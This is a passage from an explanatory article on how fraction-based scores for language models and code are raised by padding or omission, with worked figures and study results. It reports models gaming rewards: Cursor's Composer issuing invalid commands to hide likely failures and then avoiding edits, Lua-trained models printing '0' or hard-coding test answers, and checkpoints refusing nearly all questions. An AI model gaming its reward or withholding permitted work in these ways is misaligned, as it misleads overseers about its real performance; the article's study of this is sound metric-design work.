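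Summary length is harder to interpret. The new prompt forbids summaries longer than 20 percent of the article but sets no minimum, so a model can write very little. Writing less would probably help, since *From Single to Multi*, a study of multi-document summaries, found hallucinations more likely toward the end. But brevity doesn't explain the order in the table above, because the model with the lowest rate also wrote the longest summaries. A summary of normal length can also have poor coverage. A model can fill 80 words with copied sentences about one part of the article, much as Lee's captioners went on naming the same objects, and neither column would show it.

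The rates also depend heavily on the detector and the test. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, which shows a language model human-labeled examples of hallucinations before it judges a new output. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists o3-mini-high at 12.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent in the older ranking. Part of that gap comes from different test data, since FaithJudge's ranking also covers question answering and descriptions of structured data.

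## Which code metrics have the same weakness?

Software teams were judging code by fractions long before anyone trained a language model on one. Whether padding works on such a metric depends mostly on who controls the denominator:

| Metric | Fraction | Who controls the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Defect density | known defects / thousand lines of code | whoever writes the code |
| Line coverage | lines that the tests run / all lines | whoever writes the code |
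| Comment density | comment lines / all lines | whoever writes the code |
| Own tests passed | passing tests / tests written | whoever writes the tests |
| Hidden tests passed | passing tests / tests in the grader's set | the grader |
| Mutation score | planted bugs caught / bugs planted | usually the grader |
| Acceptance rate | suggestions accepted / suggestions shown | the tool that makes them |

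### Defects per thousand lines

*A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution* (2019) quotes a textbook that calls defect density the "de facto standard measure of software quality". Defect density works like an error rate, with lines of code in place of claims.

Suppose a program has 20 known defects in 10,000 lines, a defect density of 2 per thousand lines. If its programmers stretch it to 20,000 lines, for example by copying functions or breaking long expressions over several lines, the density falls to 1 per thousand, but users still run into all 20 defects. By the marginal rule derived earlier, new lines lower the density whenever they contain fewer than 2 defects per thousand, and lines that do nothing contain almost none.

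Deleting redundant code also worsens the score. If a programmer removes 4,000 such lines from the original program, none of them defective, its defect density rises to 20/6,000, or 3.3 per thousand lines. A team can also lower the figure by testing less, because only *known* defects count.

Researchers still measure defects per thousand lines of code. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) reports 110 defects in 22,444 lines during a project's in-house testing, or 4.90 per thousand, against an average of 5.9 for Java projects in an earlier survey. If the programmers had written the same software in about 18,600 lines, its 110 defects would have matched that average. Nothing suggests that they padded the code, but the comparison can't show whether the lower rate comes from fewer bugs or longer code.

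*Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial study of 19 developers who received regular feedback on their errors, measures defects per task and per hour rather than per line of code. Line counts would have misrepresented the developers' work, much of which was changing or removing existing code. After the feedback began, defects fell from 0.42 to 0.34 per task and from 0.048 to 0.040 per hour. It is reassuring that both rates fell, because splitting one job into two tasks would lower the first without changing the second. Developers may still have some control over both, for example if they log their own hours.

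Code metrics that take an average have the same weakness. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues mention models learning to split code into artificially small functions to game a complexity metric in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from the company behind the AI code editor Cursor. If the complexity metric is an average over functions, each trivial function added lowers it.

### Three ways to reach 80 percent coverage

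Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Suppose the tests run 700 of a program's 1,000 lines, and company policy requires 80 percent coverage. The programmer can:

- write new tests that run another 100 of the existing lines, for 800/1,000
- add 500 trivial lines that the existing tests will run, for 1,200/1,500
- delete 125 lines that no test runs, for 700/875

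Only the new tests check more of the program. Deleting untested lines may be the most harmful option, because those lines are often error handling. Programmers tend not to test error handling because a full disk or a dropped connection is awkward to simulate. Without that code, the program still passes the same tests but crashes when the network fails.

Even with a fixed denominator, coverage would have another weakness, because a test can run a line without checking what the line does. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that asserts only that a function's result "is not None", meaning it returned something. Such a test may run most of the function and still pass when the answer is wrong.

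Comment density is even easier to raise. A file with 100 comment lines out of 1,000 goes from 10 to 20 percent if somebody adds 125 comment lines like "increase i by one". The pass rate on self-written tests can also be raised by both omission and padding. If 8 of 10 tests pass, deleting the two failures raises the rate to 100 percent, and adding ten tests that check whether 1 equals 1 raises it to 90. This matters for coding agents, which often write both the program and its tests.

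### Hidden tests fix the denominator

Neither padding nor omission raises the score when a model's code is graded on a fixed set of hidden tests. The score behaves more like recall than precision. A program that passes 12 of 20 tests scores 0.6 however many extra functions it contains, and leaving out the code for a difficult case means failing the tests for that case.

The fraction of tests passed can give credit to programs that aren't partly right in any useful sense. If half the tests expect the answer "Yes", a program that always prints "Yes" scores 0.5. Easy tests can raise the score much as filler claims do, although the grader supplies them.

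Developers use the share of tests passed as a reward because, as with long answers, partial credit lets GRPO learn from problems that no attempt fully solves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether this reward also leads to more correct programs. They trained three open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 programming problems, with 16 attempts per problem in each training step, and changed only the reward. They used GRPO and, for one model, also RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others.

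The results below are for 403 new problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing (%) | Pass@1, share of tests (%) | Pass@16, all-or-nothing (%) | Pass@16, share of tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
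| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early learning for the DeepSeek model under GRPO, but the all-or-nothing run caught up. By the end, the two runs agreed on 97 percent of the training problems. The partial-credit model solved 45 that the other missed and missed 52 that the other solved. Li and colleagues describe the result as no reliable gain. The pass@16 figures look slightly worse for partial credit, which lost by about two points in all four comparisons.

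They also tried two fixes on the DeepSeek model. Giving harder tests more weight produced 40.4 percent at pass@1 and 55.3 percent at pass@16. Using partial credit for the first third of training and all-or-nothing credit afterwards produced 40.6 and 57.8 percent, almost exactly the same as all-or-nothing credit alone.

### Why didn't partial credit help?

Li and colleagues found that, among groups of attempts whose scores differed, 77.5 percent contained at least three different scores. They therefore ruled out the possible explanation that tests for the same problem pass or fail together, making the share of tests passed nearly all-or-nothing.

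They then tested whether the scores pushed the model toward correct solutions. They took 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 attempts passed every test, and got a correct solution to each from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They made one small training update based on the 16 failed attempts and measured whether the correct solution became more likely. On average, its likelihood hardly changed. When they added a reworded correct solution to the group, the update made the correct solution noticeably more likely. Some updates based on single failed attempts pushed the model toward the correct solution and others pushed it away, so they largely canceled out.

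In one example, the program must replace every number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied the whole grid into an enormous number and then divided it by each entry. It passed 84 percent of the tests before running out of time. Another attempt was closer to the correct method but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Training on the share of tests passed favors the slow program, even though no small fix would make it fast enough.

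To see how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed attempts into those that needed only a small fix and those that took an unproductive approach. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds. On 116 of these, the best unproductive attempt passed more tests than the best fixable one. On 225 problems, training would have made at least one unproductive attempt more likely and at least one fixable attempt less likely.

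These figures show that the share of tests passed is a noisy guide, but it can still be useful. In the other 202 of the 318 problems, the best fixable attempt passed at least as many tests as the best unproductive one. The analysis also compares every attempt with only one correct solution, though many problems have several, so an attempt with a different algorithm counts as unproductive even if it might have led to another correct program.

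### A case where partial credit worked

In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 with GRPO on competitive programming problems, including prompts that asked the model to improve its earlier solutions. Their reward is (k/T)², where T is the number of tests and k is the number passed before the first failure. A program that passes the first five of ten tests and fails the sixth scores 0.25, even if it would have passed the rest.

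They compared this with a linear reward and an all-or-nothing one. On two sets of problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the scores were:

| Reward | Older set (%) | Newer set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7 | 55.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Linear partial credit | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Squared partial credit | 70.4 | 61.6 |

Both kinds of partial credit helped, but all-or-nothing training hardly did. This conflicts with the results of Li and colleagues, who also used GRPO, so the choice of algorithm can't explain the difference. The problems may have been harder for the model, which would leave more groups with no successful attempt, so partial credit could help more.

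Stopping at the first failure may also have helped, because it removes most of the credit for lucky guesses. If 20 tests expect "Yes" or "No" in random order, a program that always prints "Yes" passes half of them, but on average only one before its first failure. Its score falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 even without squaring. The rule lowers the scores of slow programs less. If the large inputs come last, a program that is too slow for them but passes the first 84 percent of the tests still scores 0.84, or 0.71 after squaring.

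### Credit for merely running

Partial credit can also reward something other than passing tests. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write Lua, a language with relatively little training data. A program that passed every test earned 1. In two experimental runs, a program that gave a wrong answer but finished without an error earned 0.2. This bonus is fixed, so it has no denominator to pad, but the model still found an easy way to collect it.

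Many of the model's answers that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues inspected offered a "draft" program that ignored the problem, for example by printing "0". The average reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full solutions.

Printing "0" earns a nearly certain 0.2. A real attempt earns 1 if it is right, 0.2 if it runs but is wrong, and 0 if it crashes or takes too long. The real attempt has the higher expected reward only if its chance of being right is more than a quarter of its chance of crashing or timing out. For example, an attempt with a 5 percent chance of being right and a 30 percent chance of crashing earns 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.18 on average, so printing "0" is the better choice.

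The bonus was also effectively larger than it looks, because this version of GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. If no attempt in a group solves the problem, the gap between 0.2 and 0 produces exactly as strong a training signal as a gap between 1 and 0 would.

On 105 held-out problems from the competition site Codeforces, the two models trained with the bonus solved 13.3 and 15.6 percent, compared with 24.8 percent for the model trained without it. On a second benchmark, they solved 18.6 and 20.2 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. That smaller gap may be partly chance, because two all-or-nothing runs from the search for good settings scored 19.9 and 21.6 percent. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit to solutions that passed only the tests printed in the problem, but they went back to all-or-nothing rewards after models learned to hard-code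 the expected answers.

### Mutation score

Unlike the measures so far, mutation score evaluates the tests rather than the program. A tool makes many copies of a working program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. The tests *kill* a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose a function returns true if a person's age is at least 18, and a mutant requires an age above 18. A test that only checks whether the function returns something passes on both versions, as does a test that expects true for an age of 30, so the mutant survives both. A test that expects true for an age of 18 fails on the mutant, which kills it. All three tests give the same coverage because they run the same line.

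Huang and colleagues trained models to write unit tests, which are tests of a single function, using this score. A model sees a function and writes a whole set of tests at once. The main part of the reward is

0.2 × (share of the tests that pass on the correct function) + 0.8 × (mutation score)

Coverage received no weight because it largely overlaps with mutation score, is a weaker measure, and can be gamed with tests that only check that a result "is not None".

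The model can pad the 0.2 term because it chooses how many tests to write, which sets the denominator. It can't change the number of mutants, because the tool creates them before training starts. If three of the model's five tests pass on the correct function, the 0.2 term is worth 0.12. Adding five trivial tests that are sure to pass raises it to 0.16, which adds as much reward as killing another 5 percent of the mutants. Deleting the two failing tests instead raises it to 0.20.

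(Mutation score is only safe from padding if somebody else supplies the program. A developer who has killed 60 of 100 mutants could add simple functions with 100 more mutants that any test would kill, and report 80 percent.)

Extra tests never lower a mutation score, so this reward does nothing to discourage long, repetitive sets. Huang and colleagues therefore have the model write eight sets of tests for each function, and they give a set a bonus unless another of the eight scores at least as high with fewer tests, or higher with the same number. They also credit each test with the mutants it was the first to kill, and reinforce the text of productive tests more than the rest.

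A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained with the full method wrote an average of 3.0 tests per function, while the untrained model and two models trained by other methods wrote 12 to 16. Since the untrained model already wrote that many, training on a fraction probably didn't cause the long test sets, but it didn't fix them either.

The shorter sets also caught more. Counting only the first five tests in each set, the full method killed 49.9 percent of mutants, compared with 31.3 percent for MIST-RL, the strongest competing method, and 18.9 percent for training on the main reward alone. Removing the bonus for short sets lowered the full method's score to 40.0 percent, and removing the credit for individual tests lowered it to 41.2 percent. The five-test limit puts methods that write long sets at a disadvantage, but it doesn't explain the full method's whole lead. When Huang and colleagues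 compared whole sets on a sample of 100 functions, their method still supplied 61 percent of the best trade-offs between size and mutants killed. It also did better at catching real mistakes in programs submitted to coding contests, with 44.6 percent against 32.4 percent.

The bonus for short test sets brings back some risk of omission. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.30 and is larger for sets with fewer tests. If all the tests pass on the correct function, a single test that kills 33 percent of the mutants can score 0.764, while six tests that kill 50 percent score 0.75. When Huang and colleagues doubled the bonus, the sets became shorter and the mutation score fell from 49.9 to 47.2 percent.

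### Acceptance rate

Coding assistants suggest code as a programmer types, and companies often measure them by the share of suggestions that programmers accept. The tool decides when to make a suggestion, so it controls the denominator. Suppose it makes 100 suggestions and the programmer accepts 30. If it makes only the 40 most promising and the programmer accepts 20 of those, the rate rises from 30 to 50 percent. The programmer loses ten useful suggestions but also avoids 50 unwanted ones.

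Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, raised the acceptance rate without changing the language model. They trained a small filter to predict from signals such as typing speed whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, and blocked the request for a suggestion if the predicted chance was 10 percent or less. Before the filter, programmers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4 percent. Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and programmers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422, or 34.2 percent.

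Omission can explain only part of that rise. In an offline test, the filter blocked 41.6 percent of the suggestions programmers had rejected and 3.5 percent of those they had accepted. Applying these figures to the 2,190 later requests gives an expected rate of about 27 percent. Even if the filter had blocked no wanted suggestions, the rate would have reached only 28 percent. The rest must come from something else that changed between the two periods, such as the programmers' tasks or their familiarity with the tool. The study had only nine regular users and no control group.

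Two companies have published figures that allow a similar check. GitHub, which makes the Copilot assistant, reported on three 2025 releases of a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported on Cursor's equivalent. If the percentages are relative changes and the amount of coding stayed the same, multiplying the first two columns gives the change in the number of accepted suggestions:

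| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

April's model was more useful by any of these measures. In the other three releases, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter because programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions, while the number they accepted stayed about the same. That may well be worth having, since programmers had complained to GitHub about too many suggestions, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a release improved in this way or in the way April's did.

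Cursor's training reward differs from the acceptance rate. In the simplified version that the company describes, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward when its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent, and this threshold stays the same however accurate the model becomes.

A tool can also pad its acceptance rate by offering many small suggestions that are easy to accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep.

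An experiment in *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) had a similar result. It used a model to predict whether programmers would accept shorter or longer portions of solutions with a median length of seven lines. The portion with the highest predicted acceptance often ended within the first few lines. This is weak evidence about what programmers prefer, because the model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short.

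Agents that edit code directly have another way to avoid bad scores. Jackson and colleagues trained one such agent, Cursor's Composer, on users' reactions. They initially discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which removed those tasks from its record, much as excluding refusals removes unanswered questions from a factual accuracy score. The researchers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. The share of responses containing edits dropped steeply until the researchers changed the reward.

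## When is leaving out doubtful content right?

A user may want a coding agent to ask a question instead of making a risky edit, a captioner to leave out an object it can barely detect, or a model to leave a doubtful date out of a biography. Readers usually can't tell which statements in an answer are false, and a false statement can do more harm than a missing one. So some omission is good, but the right amount still has to be decided.

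### A bar set by the stakes

Suppose a correct, relevant claim is worth 1 point to the reader, a wrong one costs c points, and silence is worth 0. A claim with probability p of being correct is then worth p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive exactly when

p > c/(1 + c).

If an error does as much harm as a correct claim does good, c is 1 and a claim is worth including only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The required probability rises to two thirds when c = 2 and to 0.9 when c = 9. When c = 0, errors carry no penalty, so every guess is worth making.

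This bar depends only on how much an error harms the reader, while a fraction's bar depends on the rest of the answer. The two can still be close. In the engineer's biography, 7 of 10 claims are supported, so the fraction's bar is 0.7, near the two thirds that a reader with c = 2 would set. A guess at the engineer's birth year with a 60 percent chance of being right falls below both. Leaving it out gives a higher expected score and spares the reader an average loss of 0.2 points.

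Now suppose the model knows more about the engineer, and nine of its ten claims are supported. It is also 80 percent sure that the engineer designed a particular bridge. Adding this claim would gain the same reader 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points on average, but it would lower expected precision from 0.9 to 9.8/11, or 0.891. Training on the fraction therefore discourages a claim that the reader would want. If only 4 of 10 claims are supported, training can instead encourage a claim that the reader would not want. Adding one with an even chance of being right would raise expected precision from 0.4 to 0.409, but the reader would lose half a point on average.

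If the reader asked specifically for the birth year, leaving it out should carry a penalty. With a penalty of s points for omission and c points for a wrong year, the probability needed to include the year falls to (c − s)/(1 + c). When c = 2 and s = 0.5, an even chance of being right is enough. A hedge can also lower this threshold, because a reader who sees "probably 1831" is less likely to rely on the date, which reduces c.

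### Declining to answer short questions

When a question has a one-line answer, the answer is a single claim, so omission means declining to answer. *Accuracy on attempted questions*, the short-answer version of precision, is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions the model tried to answer. The model controls that denominator by choosing which questions to attempt. Overall accuracy divides by all the questions, so declining can never raise it.

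Amatya and colleagues gave their retrained models 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers, and had GPT-4o grade the results. The counts below follow from their published rates:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted questions | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 812 | 34 | 154 | 0.181 | −120 |
| FLAME | 851 | 32 | 117 | 0.215 | −85 |
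| FactGRPO | 414 | 52 | 534 | 0.089 | −482 |
| FAITH | 0 | 49 | 951 | 0.049 | −902 |

FLAME's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 0.181 to 0.215, but its overall accuracy went from 0.034 to 0.032, so the rise does not show a gain in knowledge. FLAME's extra abstentions were still mostly sensible. It attempted 39 fewer questions than the untrained model and gave 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good would prefer FLAME.

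The difference is small enough to be chance, since each model attempted fewer than 200 questions. Ranking answers by S/T probably didn't cause it either, because the model already declined 860 of the questions after FLAME's imitation stage, before any training on ranked pairs.

FLAME's remaining answers are right only 21.5 percent of the time, so on average they are worth having only if c is below about 0.27. With c = 1, a model that declined every question would score zero and beat all four models in the table.

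The checkpoint that KnowRL's developers released is a more extreme case. They reported that its SimpleQA accuracy rose from 1.92 to 4.56 percent, and Amatya and colleagues found a similar rise, from 2.00 to 5.71 percent, on 500 questions. This measure counts only the questions the model answered, and its refusal rate rose from 10.2 to 93.0 percent. Right answers fell from nine to two, and wrong answers from about 440 to 33.

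Judged by the stakes, this is an improvement for nearly everyone, because a model that is wrong 98 percent of the time should decline most questions. It is unclear whether the model was selective about which questions it declined. If it had picked 35 questions at random and answered them as its base model would, it would have got 0.7 right on average. It got two right, which is more than that but far too few to rule out luck.

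KnowRL's reward sets a sensible bar for when to answer, but a training run can miss it in either direction. A right answer earns 2, declining earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1 (there are separate terms for format and for facts in the reasoning). An attempt with probability p of being right is therefore worth 3p − 1 on average, which beats declining when p is above two thirds, as with c = 2. Four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs ended up refusing 97 to 100 percent of the questions. Another run, with the settings from the original paper, including its imitation stage, refused only 0.2 percent and earned an average reward of about −0.64, although refusing everything would have earned at least 0.

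### Stating the threshold in the question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing because most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". That amounts to setting c to 0, and they prove that declining is then never the best response. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

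The paper proposes writing a *confidence target* t into each question's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. This is the earlier formula solved for the penalty, so a target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, 0.75 means 3, and 0.9 means 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.) Several national exams have used such penalties and told students about them beforehand.

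Tests should state the target because no single penalty is correct for everybody. As Kalai and colleagues point out, the harm from an error depends on the problem, the application and the users. If a test doesn't state its penalty, the choice of penalty determines whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher. If the penalty is in the instructions, a single model can do best at every setting by adjusting to it. Kalai and colleagues would add such targets to the benchmarks developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench for programming, because a separate hallucination test can't do much if all the main tests still reward guessing.

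A model can still give an answer when its confidence target, t, is high. Kalai and colleagues describe the ideal as the most useful response in which the model is at least t confident. For example, a model that can't name the exact day of somebody's birthday might still be able to answer "Sometime in autumn".

Models can learn to follow a stated target, though it seems to take some care. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that used the same penalty formula, drew targets at random and trained with GRPO. The size of the reward gave the model little direct signal for distinguishing targets. One likely reason is the rescaling in some versions of GRPO, which also inflated the bonus for Lua programs that merely ran. With this rescaling, a penalty of 9 produces the same update as a penalty of 1 in a group with only wrong answers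 and refusals. The new method, RLEC, schedules the targets during training, and a single model learned to answer more or less freely depending on the target in the prompt.

### An index that subtracts wrong answers

Some public rankings now use a fixed error penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and models must answer from memory. The score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. This sets the error penalty c to 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above one half. The denominator counts every question, so declining can't shrink it. The prompt tells the model that declining is better than a wrong answer and that it should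 answer only if it is confident, but gives no numerical threshold.

A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models when the test came out. Jackson, Keating and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as a limitation, but it follows directly from c = 1. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so anyone who weighs the two equally would have been better off with no answers than with answers from the other 33.

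That has changed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from autumn 2026, has Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in third with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, so it must be wrong on about 22 percent of the questions. Carbon's score and its published hallucination rate imply that it is right on about 59 percent and wrong on about 5. Changing the penalty changes the order:

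| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Score with c = 0 | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 59 | 54 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 24 |

The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.54. Fable gives roughly nine more right answers and seventeen more wrong ones per hundred questions, so about 35 percent of its extra answers are right. They are worth having only for someone who needs less than 35 percent of them to be right.

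The test's *hallucination rate* divides the wrong answers by all the answers that aren't fully right, including refusals. A model can therefore lower its rate by declining more often, and a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. A model that answered 5,999 questions correctly and got one wrong would have a rate of 100 percent. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent, but isn't among the top three by score, which means it is right on less than half of the questions.

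Artificial Analysis (2026) also uses this test in its main Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10 percent for accuracy and 5 percent for "non-hallucination". If the second part is one minus the hallucination rate, it can penalize knowledge. A model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 refusals out of 100 earns 6.8 points for accuracy and 5 × 10/32 = 1.56 for non-hallucination, or 8.36 in total. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it had declined, it earns 6.9 and 5 × 9/31 = 1.45, or 8.35. The drop is tiny, but a correct answer shouldn't lower the score at all.

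### Who is better off with silence?

Leaving out doubtful content does little harm when another source can supply the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues suggest that cautious models with limited knowledge may suit systems that can pass a question to a search tool. Their example, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was right on only 16 percent of the questions but had a hallucination rate of 26 percent. Such a system would search after "I don't know" but not after a wrong answer. A pharmacist checking a dose also has good reason to set c high.

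For other people, a gap is worse than an error. A historian looking for leads about the engineer may be happy to check five false leads to find a true one, which puts c at 0.2 or less and the bar at one sixth or lower. Similarly, someone who wants a list of possible causes for a machine fault may never check a cause that the list leaves out.

A person who gets "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but a reader of a biography can't tell that the model left out a detail. The model could say that it left out details it wasn't sure of, but a fraction-based reward doesn't encourage this, because such a sentence usually contains no claim to score.

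Caution may also make answers less useful in ways that factuality scores don't measure. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters, its biographies scored 2.6 points higher on FActScore than those from ordinary preference training. But a judge model chose FLAME's answers to general instructions only 37.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.2 percent in the original paper. Amatya and colleagues had to substitute their own reward models, so the lower rate can't be attributed to omission alone.

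### Telling restraint from silence for the score

Higher accuracy on attempted questions doesn't show whether a model declined the questions it was likely to get wrong or declined indiscriminately. To tell the difference, it helps most to know how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined. With its extra refusals on SimpleQA, FLAME gave up two right answers out of 39. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, FactGRPO declined about 212 more questions than the untrained model. It gave about 151 fewer right answers and 61 fewer wrong ones, so most of the answers it gave up were correct. With c = 2, a user would be about 29 points worse off. Amatya and colleagues link this loss to a change in output format, which suggests that many of the refusals had little to do with doubt.

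These are net changes, and comparing individual questions would be better. They also depend on the grader. A second grading model changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, although FactGRPO's large loss remained. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer can fail an exact-match test because the list of accepted answers is incomplete. A model trained on such grades would decline some questions it could have answered.

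A model can base restraint on the average probability it gives to the words of its answer. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found that, given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher average probability 73 to 86 percent of the time, even for a model with a billion parameters. If a model's refusals don't track a signal like this, they probably aren't a response to uncertainty.

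A calibrated model should also hold back more when mistakes matter more. Kalai and colleagues suggest auditing models by changing the stated confidence threshold and comparing right and wrong answers at each level. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose and as its confidence fell. Without a stated threshold, it tended to decline when its confidence fell below about 39 percent, which corresponds to c = 0.63.

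The wording of an "I don't know" option shouldn't matter. Artificial Analysis (2026) now uses ten different phrasings of it in one of its tests, which makes it harder for a model to do well by favoring a familiar phrase.

An improvement in overall accuracy is the easiest evidence to interpret, since a model can't raise its accuracy by declining to answer more questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), the newer OpenAI model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 8 points higher than its predecessor's, and its hallucination rate was 54 percent, down from 60. Declining more often could explain the lower hallucination rate and guessing more often could explain the higher accuracy, but neither could explain both.

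A direct test for long answers would keep one doubtful claim and the stated target the same while changing the rest of the answer. A researcher could ask for the engineer's birth year in a biography of mostly well-documented facts, and again in one of mostly obscure facts. A model that considers what is at stake for the reader should treat the year the same way in both, while a model that has learned to maximize the fraction of its claims that are correct would tend to drop it from the first and keep it in the second.

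## Does pairing precision with recall fix it?

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is never more than twice the smaller of the two. If the reader needed ten facts and an answer gives just one of them and nothing else, then P = 1 and R = 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18, so a model can't earn a high F1 by saying almost nothing.

Suppose again that a good answer about the engineer needs twelve facts, and that seven of the biography's ten claims are among them. The biography's F1 is 0.64. Deleting the other three claims and two of the seven raises precision to 1.0 but lowers F1 to 0.59.

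### Where F1 sets the bar

If N is the number of facts the answer needs, and every supported claim is one of them, then P = S/T, R = S/N, and F1 simplifies to 2S/(T + N). Apart from the factor of 2, this is the smoothed fraction S/(T + m) from earlier, with m = N. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score when p is above S/(T + N), which is half the current F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed one half, so adding a claim that is more likely right than wrong always raises the expected F1.

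The bar can easily be too low, though. For the engineer it is 7/22, or 0.32, so adding a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right raises the score. A reader would set the bar there if their error penalty c were about 0.47. Even at a perfect F1, the bar only rises to the level that matches c = 1, so F1 doesn't suit a reader who minds an error twice as much as they value a correct claim (c = 2).

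Whether padding raises F1 depends on how the designer treats true claims that aren't among the N facts. If they count as correct in the precision score, ten fillers raise the engineer's F1 from 0.64 to 0.69. Recall stays at 7/12, so filler can't raise F1 above 0.74. If unlisted claims count as errors, ten fillers lower F1 to 0.44, but adding a useful fact that the list's author forgot would also lower it.

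The protection F1 gives therefore depends on how good the list is. Captioning has the best kind of list, COCO's record of the objects in each image, which probably helps explain why captioners lost almost no recall under the F1 reward.

### A checklist of what the model already knows

Nobody has a complete list of facts for an open-ended question, but a designer can draw up a checklist of facts that a good answer should include. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build theirs from the model's own answers. Their method, KLCF, prepares the checklist before training starts:

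1. The base model answers each question eight times, at a high temperature so that the answers vary.
2. A small model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. A checker compares each claim with ten Wikipedia documents and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
4. A filter removes duplicates and unimportant facts from the supported claims, and the rest become the checklist.

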